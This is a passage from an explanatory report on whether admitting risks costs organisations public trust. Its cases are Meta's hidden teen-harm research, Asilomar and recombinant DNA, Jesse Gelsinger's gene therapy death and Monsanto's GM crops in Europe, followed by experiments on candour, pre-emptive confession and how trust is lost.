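The survey of unwanted advances is probably the best evidence of a specific harm, because a 14-year-old can say whether a stranger has sent her a sexual message, even though she may not know why she is unhappy. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who worked on the survey, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about such harms on the day Haugen testified. He told the Senate in 2023 that the company had not acted on his warning. Meta replied that it had introduced more than 30 tools to protect teenagers.

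The experiment became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts. The districts alleged that Meta had dropped the project after the unwelcome result, and that one employee had compared this to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed.

Academics had already published a similar result. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and found that their wellbeing improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the evidence didn't show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population. Meta's research was therefore good reason to fix particular features, but not proof that Instagram had caused a general decline in teenagers' mental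 health.

### Did the leaks discourage further research?

Zuckerberg responded to Haugen that it was "just not true" that the company put profit first. He also argued that attacking companies for studying their effects would teach them that it was safer not to study them. This objection is serious, because a company that never surveys its users has no embarrassing findings to leak, though Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in ending the criticism.

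Later whistleblowers described something similar at Meta. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied the company's virtual reality products, told the Senate that Meta's lawyers had restricted research on harm to children after the 2021 leaks. Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of its virtual reality work since 2022, including some on young people's safety. The dispute is about which questions researchers were allowed to ask, so the number of studies doesn't settle it.

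Meta has also taken legal action against a critic. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company. Meta said that it had fired her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that the book, which became a bestseller, contained false accusations.

### Verdicts, age limits and profits

Dozens of American states sued Meta in October 2023, and thousands of families and school districts have brought similar claims. Two juries ruled against the company in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its products were for children. The other, in Los Angeles, found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta. Meta disputed both verdicts.

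Internal documents are especially useful in such cases because they help show what a company knew, as the engineer's memo did in the case of the jamming door lock. The plaintiffs could have used published studies to argue that Instagram was harmful, but not to show what its managers had read.

Governments have also set age limits. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. Denmark, France and Spain have moved towards their own limits.

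The secret research was only one influence on these laws. The premier of South Australia, who helped start the Australian campaign, has said he acted after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt relied heavily on public data about teenagers' mental health. Parents could also see for themselves how much time their children spent on their phones.

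All this meets the definition of backlash, but it has not yet damaged Meta's business much. The figures below come from the company's annual results, and the user counts cover all its apps.

| Year | Daily users in December (billions) | Revenue ($ billions) | Profit ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.82 | 118 | 39 |
| 2022 | 2.96 | 117 | 23 |
| 2023 | 3.19 | 135 | 39 |
| 2024 | 3.35 | 165 | 62 |
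| 2025 | 3.58 | 201 | 60 |

Meta's profit fell sharply in the year after Haugen's disclosures, but its number of users rose. The fall in profit had other causes, including heavy spending on virtual reality and new privacy settings on Apple's phones, which Meta expected to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. At its 2025 rate of profit, Meta earns the equivalent of the New Mexico penalty in a little over two days. If 2,000 more plaintiffs each won $4.2 million from it, the total would be $8.4 billion, or about seven weeks' profit. The company has warned investors that the cases could lead to a material loss, but a loss of that size wouldn't end the business.

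American teenagers have also stayed on Instagram. The Pew Research Center found that 62% of them used it in 2022 and 61% in 2024, though the share who thought social media mostly harmed people their age rose from 32% to 48% over roughly the same period.

People may keep using a product that they wish nobody had. In a 2023 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up Instagram for four weeks. The average student wanted $47 if other students kept their accounts, but would have paid $10 to have everybody at the university give it up together. User numbers are therefore a poor measure of how people feel about a product, and an age limit that applies to a whole class at once might be more popular with teenagers than their use of social media suggests.

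### Who could act on the disclosures?

Opponents of nuclear power had more ways to turn distrust into costs than critics of social media do. Each reactor needed a licence, which opponents could challenge at a public hearing. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest would owe another $100 million for every year of delay. Meta needs no licence to add a feature to Instagram, and an angry parent may have to sue and wait years for a trial. This difference would have made reactors more vulnerable even if the public had distrusted both industries equally.

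In both cases, secrecy made disclosure more damaging to the organisation's credibility. The Brookhaven update contained little new science, and Meta's survey on body image was modest evidence, but they attracted attention partly because the commission and Meta had hidden them. The commission also lost its monopoly over nuclear policy, and Meta's documents became evidence against it in court. But an organisation can suffer much more than its technology. Utilities were still running reactors when Congress abolished the commission, and billions of people use Instagram while distrusting the company that owns it.

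Neither history includes a similar organisation that published everything, so we can't tell from them how much candour would have helped. WASH-740 suggests that publishing can do harm too. Both cases are known only because the hidden research became public. Other companies may have hidden similar research successfully, so concealment may work more often than these two examples suggest.

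## Why were three uses of genetic engineering received so differently?

Genetic engineering, unlike nuclear power and social media, has an example of an organisation publishing its worries early. In 1974 biologists announced that some of their own experiments might be dangerous and stopped doing them, and the technique became a foundation of modern medicine. In 1999 researchers in a gene therapy trial failed to tell volunteers about earlier bad results, and an 18-year-old died. Also in the 1990s, Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, ignored its own staff's warnings about selling genetically modified (GM) food in Europe, and lost the market.

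Candour wasn't the only difference between these stories, so they make a weaker case for it than they seem to. The accidents that biologists feared in 1974 never happened, early gene therapies seldom worked, and Americans ate the same crops that Europeans refused.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the new piece every time it divides. Drug companies now use such bacteria to make human insulin.

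In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, learned that Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Pollack phoned Berg and urged him not to (Stevens and Newman, 2025, *Asilomar déjà vu?*). Berg was far better established and could have ignored the call, but some months later he agreed to postpone the experiment.

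Other laboratories could soon do similar work. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments until they could meet, and scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, gathered at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

The participants had very little evidence. Nobody knew how well laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, or whether the added DNA would help them. They therefore agreed to match the strength of containment to the suspected danger, which they could do with rough guesses. The table gives examples from the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

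| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that don't normally swap genes | Also restricted access, and no sucking up liquids by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Also gloves, air that flows inwards, and weakened bacteria |
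| High | Making a very virulent germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Also air locks, showers, and treatment of air and waste |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | Scientists should not do the experiment yet |

The weakened bacteria were strains that could hardly grow outside a laboratory. They were valuable because they and the sealed rooms would fail for different reasons, which avoids much of the shared-cause problem described earlier with the two backup pumps. For example, a researcher might carry bacteria past the air locks on a sleeve, but the bacteria would probably still die. The participants promised to share safer strains freely and told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them.

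The participants also expected to change the rules. They wanted the strictest protection at the start, and wrote that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into official guidelines in 1976. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants.

### What happened in Cambridge?

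The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no say at Asilomar. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge for moderate-risk genetic engineering, in an old building with an ant problem. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings where he voiced worries about incurable diseases and monsters. The city council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended.

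The city then appointed a panel of residents who had no stake in the research, including a nurse and a man who sold heating oil. The panel spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions. The council made the recommendations law the next month. Within a few years biotechnology companies began to move in, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres.

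Clear local rules may have reassured those companies, but they also wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel at least shows that ordinary people with the power to recommend a ban didn't necessarily want one.

The national rules loosened at about the same time. According to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), officials made several major revisions from 1979 to 1983, as they learned that the risks were lower than expected. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

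In this sense the warning was partly a false alarm. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the general pause lasted only about seven months, and scientists relaxed the strictest rules within a few years. By the C/L rule, precautions this brief were worth taking even if the chance of a laboratory-made epidemic was very small. The scientists' first estimate of the danger also didn't have to be right, because they had planned to revise it.

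### What did Asilomar leave out?

The organisers had mixed motives. Stevens and Newman quote one of them, the biologist David Baltimore, describing the meeting in 1974 as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alex Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalls that the legal experts warned the scientists to be careful, or less sympathetic people would step in.

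The Asilomar organisers excluded biological weapons, human genetic engineering and most of the public from the discussion. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people thought a new treaty had largely dealt with weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly expanding its weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering. Deliberate misuse was therefore already under way when the scientists at Asilomar set it aside and prepared for accidents, which didn't happen. They probably couldn't have stopped the programme, but they might have noticed how much they were assuming.

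Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation wins scientists autonomy in the short run but ultimately creates "reactive distrust". The Cambridge dispute, which began little more than a year after Asilomar, fits this view. The dispute cooled once residents had a real part in the decision, which suggests a remedy. But Americans went on to take recombinant insulin and, later, to eat GM soya, which shows little sign of lasting distrust.

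In February 2025, a second meeting at Asilomar marked the fiftieth anniversary of the first. About 300 people came, including social scientists, artists and officials, and they discussed subjects that the participants in 1975 had left out or could not have foreseen, such as weapons, AI and mirror bacteria. Groups of participants wrote 27 "entreaties" instead of a joint statement, and each entreaty needed support from only 10% of those attending.

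Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists in 1975 promised to restrict their own work, whereas the 2025 entreaties mostly ask somebody else to act. A government agency could turn the 1975 promise into rules, but the entreaties offer nothing similar to enforce. Even a joint promise would have been less effective in 2025 than in 1975, when few laboratories could do the work and most American ones depended on the NIH. According to Rice University, the makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, but within a month of the model's publication a user had put the data back in and posted the result online.

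These special conditions are also the main rival explanation for recombinant DNA's success. The field was small, it had one powerful funder and almost no industry, and it soon produced useful medicines. Above all, nobody had an accident, so while the scientists' openness may have protected the technology from a backlash, that protection was never tested.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a gene. The gene's carrier, or "vector", is usually a virus that researchers have altered so that it can't multiply.

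Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of a rare disorder called OTC deficiency, in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. He controlled it with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He didn't expect to benefit, but hoped to help babies with the severe form, who often die. Doctors infused an altered cold virus, an adenovirus, into the artery supplying his liver. He was the eighteenth volunteer and the second to receive the highest dose. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

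This trial had raised concerns before it began. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that the NIH's advisory committee approved it in 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions. Some members had questioned the use of volunteers with mild disease and the plan to send the virus straight to the liver. The researchers agreed to put the virus into the general bloodstream instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later asked them to return to sending it straight to the liver, and nobody told the committee.

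The consent form did warn that the virus could inflame the liver and that this could be life-threatening. But the researchers didn't tell Gelsinger that monkeys had died after receiving the virus, or that earlier volunteers had suffered serious liver reactions. According to the National Academies, the FDA found that somebody had altered the consent form after its approval.

The more important omission was the reactions in earlier volunteers. These were a much stronger warning than the monkeys' deaths, because the trial's rules required the researchers to stop when reactions became that severe. The monkeys that died had received more than 15 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight, and monkeys given his dose had only minor liver damage. The deaths were relevant to his decision, but they didn't show that he was likely to die.

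The university maintained that the death was "simply not foreseeable". That may be true of the exact reaction. James Wilson, who led the gene therapy institute, now suspects that an earlier infection had primed Gelsinger's immune system, though he told Scientific American in *Gene therapy* that no blood samples remain to test the idea. But the researchers could have prevented the death without understanding the reaction. If they had followed their rule, they would have stopped the trial before Gelsinger received the virus, at least until they and the FDA had looked into the liver reactions.

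Money may have made the researchers less cautious. Wilson had founded a company, Genovo, that gave his institute more than $4 million a year, and he and his family held a 30% stake in it. A university committee had noticed the conflict of interest in 1995 and told him to give up his voting rights. Steinbrook found that the draft minutes of one meeting included a question about how the university could avoid liability if a patient died. The question isn't in the final version. Wilson has said that money played no part in any clinical decision.

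Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the doctors for nearly three months. He changed his mind in December 1999, at a public meeting where he learned that the treatment had never worked in people. He had believed it was working because of what one of the researchers had told him. This is only one man's experience, but he had accepted his son's death as an honest accident until he learned what the researchers had kept from him and his son.

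### Thirty-nine reports out of 691

After Gelsinger's death, officials reminded other researchers that they had to report serious problems in gene therapy trials. Reports of 691 such problems from the previous seven years emerged. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) notes that researchers had reported only 39 of them (about 6%) promptly.

This doesn't mean that gene therapy harmed 691 people. Many of the volunteers had advanced cancer or other serious diseases and might have died or become ill anyway. Three of the first six patients died in one trial, which its organisers suspended in June 1999, but all the participants were terminally ill. Some researchers may also have reported problems to the FDA but not the NIH. The two agencies had different reporting rules, and the FDA had to keep most of what it received confidential.

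The missing reports mattered because each trial was small. A doctor who sees one bad liver reaction among 18 volunteers can easily blame bad luck, but someone who sees similar reactions in five trials has reason to suspect the virus. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* describes patients in the drug company Schering-Plough's liver cancer trials who suffered serious side effects, including changes in liver function. Those trials used methods similar to the University of Pennsylvania's, but the details became public only after Gelsinger's death.

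In January 2000 the FDA stopped all trials at Wilson's institute. In early February Senator Bill Frist said federal oversight of gene therapy "is failing", according to BioCentury's *Gene therapy under the gun* (2000). The university settled with the Gelsinger family, and in 2005 it paid the government $517,496 without admitting wrongdoing. Wilson accepted limits on his research with people until 2010.

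### Did gene therapy lose a decade?

Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the gene-editing method CRISPR, told *Distillations* that the case made gene therapy mostly "go away" for at least ten years. Some laboratories closed, and others switched to other research. Researchers avoided the term "gene therapy" in grant applications. In Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*, Richard Jude Samulski recalls telling people in the mid-2000s that he worked on "biological nanoparticles".

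The setback looks milder when measured by the number of trials. A database kept by the *Journal of Gene Medicine* shows about 115 new gene therapy trials worldwide in 1999, and roughly 80 to 120 in each of the next ten years. The rapid growth of the 1990s stopped, but researchers kept testing treatments on people. Investors did become more cautious, though biotechnology share prices also collapsed in 2000 for reasons that had little to do with Gelsinger's death.

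The rival explanation is that the vectors weren't ready. A 1995 review for the NIH found shortcomings in all of them. Before Gelsinger's death, doctors had treated almost 4,000 patients in some 500 trials with virtually no success, according to *Science News*. Then, from 2002 to 2004, five of 20 children in European trials for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia, because a different kind of virus had inserted its gene beside one that can cause cancer. One child died. The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* reports that researchers also halted a promising haemophilia trial after apparent immune reactions.

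Wilson thinks the field was heading for trouble anyway. He has an obvious reason to say so, but experience abroad supports him. China approved an adenovirus-based gene therapy in 2003 without a comparable scandal, but the therapy never became an important cancer treatment elsewhere. In Europe, regulators let one team treat only one child at a time, so treating its first 14 patients took eight years. The regulators were responding to a known danger of the vectors, not to a cover-up.

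So the concealment probably explains much of the shame attached to the field and some of the lost money, but not most of the delay. The scandal may even have sped up the solution, because Wilson turned to adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which provoke weaker immune reactions, and his laboratory found many new ones and shared them with other researchers. But Samulski had been working on AAVs since before Gelsinger's death, so they would probably have replaced adenoviruses eventually.

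European regulators approved a treatment for a childhood immune disorder in 2016, and the FDA approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. By late 2021, more than 1,220 trials were under way or planned. Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby whose disorder, like Gelsinger's, let ammonia build up in his blood. They made a gene editor for his mutation and delivered it in tiny particles of fat, so they didn't need a virus. Early in 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on how to approve such made-to-order treatments.

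Patients still die after gene therapy, and people still argue about disclosure. In 2025 two teenagers with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving an AAV treatment from the company Sarepta, and a man died in a trial of a related treatment. Sarepta left the third death out of a major announcement to investors, and the news came out within days. Its share price collapsed and the FDA restricted the treatment, but this time other companies' trials went on. By then gene therapy had cured some people, which gave patients and regulators a reason to distinguish a problem with one product from a problem with the whole field.

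### GM crops in Europe

Monsanto's first important GM crops were soya that survived the company's weedkiller and maize that made its own insecticide. American farmers adopted them quickly from 1996, and today more than 90% of the maize and soya grown in the United States is genetically modified. In Europe the same products caused a fiasco, according to the journalist Michael Skapinker.

Kate Fish, Monsanto's vice-president for public policy, told Skapinker that colleagues in Europe had warned of "some issues", but that head office had treated the warnings as "fringe signals". Monsanto doesn't seem to have punished anyone for raising them. Its executives spent so much time with scientists who were comfortable with the technology that they couldn't imagine how it looked to anybody else.

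In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, who worked at a research institute in Scotland, said on television that experimental GM potatoes had harmed rats. The institute suspended him and didn't renew his contract. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later judged his experiments too flawed to support his conclusion. His warning was probably a false alarm, but his treatment allowed campaigners to present him as a scientist who had lost his job for telling the truth.

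Monsanto responded to its critics in late 1998 with full-page newspaper advertisements. As Reuters Events recounts, Britain's advertising regulator ruled that the advertisements had misled readers by implying that British authorities had fully tested GM foods and found them safe. Supermarkets began to remove GM products. In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted to a Greenpeace conference that the company had "irritated and antagonised more people than it had persuaded", according to The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*.

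The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods from October 1998 to May 2004. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that this moratorium had caused undue delay, but by then Monsanto had effectively closed its European GM business. Farmers in Spain and Portugal still grow one type of GM maize, and European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya.

### Was it mad cow disease?

Fish blamed the reaction partly on BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people. Americans had no such reason to distrust their food regulators. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain at the time, disagreed. He told Reuters Events that people in Japan, where BSE had not been an issue, also opposed GM food.

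The Conversation notes that two British supermarket chains sold purée made from GM tomatoes until 1997 without incident. Shoppers were still buying it well after the government's admission about BSE, so the disease alone can't have turned them against GM food. The tins were clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée. But the GM soya arrived from America already mixed with ordinary soya and went into many processed foods whose labels didn't mention it. Fish said nobody should alter people's food without asking them first. The soya also saved farmers money without benefiting shoppers.

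The lack of choice can't be the whole explanation either, because Monsanto didn't ask Americans, and the United States had no national labelling requirement for GM food until 2022. A better explanation is that Europeans had recently learned to distrust official assurances, had strong environmental groups and fierce national newspapers, and saw no benefit in GM food. Their governments also had more power to block a product. A GM crop needed support from enough member states, while in the United States federal agencies could approve it without the states' agreement. As with reactor licences, the same distrust could do more damage where opponents had a formal way to act on it.

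Fish said it was "so hard to say" whether listening to its European staff would have saved Monsanto. The company could have kept GM soya separate and labelled it, but that would have been expensive, and the labels might have helped campaigners organise a boycott.

The critics' predictions had a mixed record. In 2016 the National Academies found no sign that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. But weeds did become resistant to Monsanto's weedkiller. British field trials published in 2003 also found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in fields of the ordinary crops. GM maize fields had more, because farmers were using harsher weedkillers on ordinary maize. Calling GM crops "Frankenstein food" or "perfectly safe" left out that the danger depended on the crop and how farmers sprayed it.

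### Who delayed Golden Rice?

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000, and its supporters consider it the clearest example of deaths caused by too much caution. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing it.

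That estimate treats the rice as available from about 2000. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that a child would have had to eat an unrealistic amount of rice to get enough. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared in 2005, and breeders then had to move the trait into varieties farmers wanted. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development scholar Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that poor yields were holding the rice back more than activists were. In one early line, the new DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, so breeders had to start again with a different line.

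Opposition and regulation did cause some of the delay. Greenpeace campaigned against the rice for years, and protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. The rules also required expensive tests that ordinary new varieties don't need. The Philippines approved the rice for growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace and others sued.

The rice's supporters also damaged its reputation by concealing what it was. In a study published in 2012, researchers fed it to Chinese schoolchildren to measure how much vitamin A they absorbed, without telling their parents that it was genetically modified. The result was encouraging, but China dismissed three officials and the journal retracted the paper. The parents might well have agreed to a meal that could help other children, but the researchers didn't ask them properly, which gave the rice's opponents a real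 scandal.

Some of the blame for the lost years therefore belongs to Greenpeace and cautious governments, but the 1.4 million figure can't measure how much. It also leaves out the progress several countries made against the deficiency with vitamin capsules while the breeders were still working.

### Europe's rules in 2026

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the resulting plants fell under the EU's 2001 law on GM organisms. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate law, which the European Commission says will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the 2001 law still applies.

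The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that the law creates two categories. A plant falls into the first if conventional breeding could have produced the same limited changes. Sellers will have to label its seed, but the plant will be exempt from most GM rules. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and full labelling, and national governments may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

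Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide can't enter the first category, however small the genetic change. Monsanto brought these two traits to Europe in the 1990s.

Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to Europe's GM rules in three decades. Critics at Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors GM crops, say the EU has deregulated most new GM plants despite fierce opposition. Seed will be labelled but food will not, so European consumers will once again be eating something new without being told. If they also object, the decision not to label food may repeat Monsanto's mistake with soya.

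### Comparing the three

Comparing reactions within each case is more informative than comparing the three cases with each other, because fewer things differ. Cambridge residents let the research go ahead once they had a say in it. Paul Gelsinger turned against his son's doctors when he learned what they had left out. British shoppers bought labelled purée but rejected unlabelled soya. In all three cases, people tolerated a risk better when somebody had told them about it and let them choose. However, the purée was also cheaper, and the other two cases involve only one city and one father.

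| | Recombinant DNA | Gene therapy | GM crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people foresaw** | Biologists feared new diseases | Reviewers feared harm to volunteers with mild disease | Monsanto's European staff expected public opposition |
| **Response to the warning** | A pause, then strict rules that officials later relaxed | Researchers kept going and didn't tell volunteers about bad results | Head office ignored it |
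| **What happened to the technology** | It spread quickly | Growth stalled for about a decade, then recovered | Farmers barely grow it, but livestock eat it |
| **Main rival explanation** | Nobody had a serious accident | The vectors weren't ready | Distrust after BSE, no benefit to shoppers, and national vetoes |

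## Does admitting risks cost public support?

The histories of nuclear power, social media and genetic engineering differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of candour, so measuring it takes an experiment. If researchers randomly assign people to read either a candid message or a reassuring one, any difference between the groups' reactions that is too large to be due to chance must come from the messages.

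In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish, different descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some read specific good news about it. Others read specific bad news, for example that it was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

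Specific bad news made people less willing to have the vaccine, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by bad news is "reason-based", so officials can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having. They will also need people's trust in the next health crisis.

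Vagueness gained the authorities very little. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, point out that in Petersen's study bad news reduced willingness to be vaccinated barely more than the vague message did. Good news about the imaginary vaccine increased support, although participants couldn't check it. An official who invented such news would presumably also gain more support than one who was vague or disclosed bad news, until someone discovered the lie.

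Admitting risks reduced support for nuclear power in an experiment reported in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. British participants read either a persuasive message about nuclear plants or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. Those who read the balanced message supported nuclear power significantly less, but rated the information as more trustworthy. A similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines found no difference in people's intentions. In both experiments, people who started out neutral or hostile trusted the balanced message more. An industry most needs to reach these people, but they may trust a message without agreeing with it.

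Exaggerating the doubt about a risk can reduce both public support and trust in an organisation. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, despite a large body of research against one. Robert Böhm and colleagues tested the old and new wording on 2,989 American adults. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the CDC less. The new wording also included a claim that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, which may have reduced trust by itself.

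### When worse news arrives later

Stedtnitz and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty softens the effect of later bad news. In December 2020 they told 2,165 UK residents how safe or how effective a hypothetical vaccine was. Some people saw a single figure, while others also saw the range it probably lay in. Everyone then read an update that moved the figure to the bad end of that range. For example, the estimated chance of a serious side effect rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

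Giving a range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only clear negative effect was that people who also read why the estimate was uncertain rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were significantly more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure. The result for safety was similar but not quite significant.

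*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested how 328 British adults reacted when a vaccine turned out to be less effective than an imaginary government representative had said. The representative told some of them that the vaccine was 60% effective, and told the others that it was 50% to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then learned that the figure was nearer 40%. The two groups had started with equal trust in the representative, but the group that heard the confident version lost more of it. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, which means that a random person from that group had roughly a 60% chance of losing more trust than a random person from the other. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, by the same margin.

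The candid announcement helped even though 40% lay outside its range. The benefit may not have come from the range, though, because the announcement also used softer language throughout, such as saying that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections.

Batteux and colleagues also describe research on investment forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Investors had less trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but they didn't withdraw their money. Similarly, Meta's users stayed after its reputation suffered.

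### Confessing before somebody else tells

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side does, a tactic called "stealing thunder". Kipling Williams and colleagues tested it on mock jurors in 1993 and found that it reduced the damage. Later researchers found that it also helps companies and politicians. People seem to treat an admission as evidence of honesty because it goes against the speaker's interest.

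*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on what a confession should include. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Across the six, confessors seemed more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert, if they explained why they were confessing or how they had discovered the problem. Such explanations could help a company that knows something has gone wrong but doesn't yet have all the facts. The researchers doubt that every explanation would help, though. A company might, for example, have to admit that it confessed only because an employee had threatened to expose it.

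The advantage can disappear if people recognise the tactic. In a 2003 mock-trial study by Lara Dolnik and colleagues, it vanished when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors. Lee, in *Weathering the crisis* (2016), found that confessing first worked better when people didn't realise the organisation was trying to persuade them. It also worked better on people who were already attached to the brand, and it didn't change how serious they thought the crisis was. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well in every culture.

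A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined a related question, whether persuaders should mention opposing arguments. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that ignored it. Messages that raised an objection without answering it were less persuasive than messages that ignored it, except in advertising, where the two were about equally persuasive. A company that admits its lock can jam should therefore also say what it has done about the problem.

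Experiments on stealing thunder compare a confession with exposure by somebody else, but an organisation with a secret may hope that nobody will ever expose it. Suppose that admitting a risk would lose the organisation 4 points of public support now, while exposure would lose it 20. With these invented figures, concealment loses less support on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. The experiments help to estimate the two losses but not the chance of exposure, which depends on how many people know. A manager who expects to leave before any exposure is even less likely to face it. The calculation also leaves out harm to the people whom an early warning would have protected.

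### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in "Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy" (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how much 45 hypothetical news items about a local nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as falsified records, lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news with a large effect was that local people would get a board with the legal power to shut the plant.

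Slovic gave several reasons for the imbalance. An accident is a visible event, while a year without one isn't news. People also give bad news more weight and consider its sources more credible. Once they distrust an organisation, they avoid contact with it and so miss evidence that might change their minds.

Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the claim in 2004 by asking nearly 400 British people about GM food. On average, bad news again had more effect. But most people in Britain who had an opinion on GM food opposed it, and much of the imbalance disappeared when the researchers grouped participants by their existing views. Supporters gave more weight to good news and opponents to bad news. Bad news still had more effect on people with middling views. Mathew White and Richard Eiser reported in 2005 that the imbalance also depended on how dangerous the industry was and on whether the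 news was about a specific event or a general policy.

A trusted organisation may survive admitting a risk, because its supporters will interpret the news kindly. An organisation that people already distrust has less protection, and even good news may not help it. The Atomic Energy Commission had more goodwill in 1965, when it hid its accident study, than in 1973, when the study came out.

### Harm from something meant to protect

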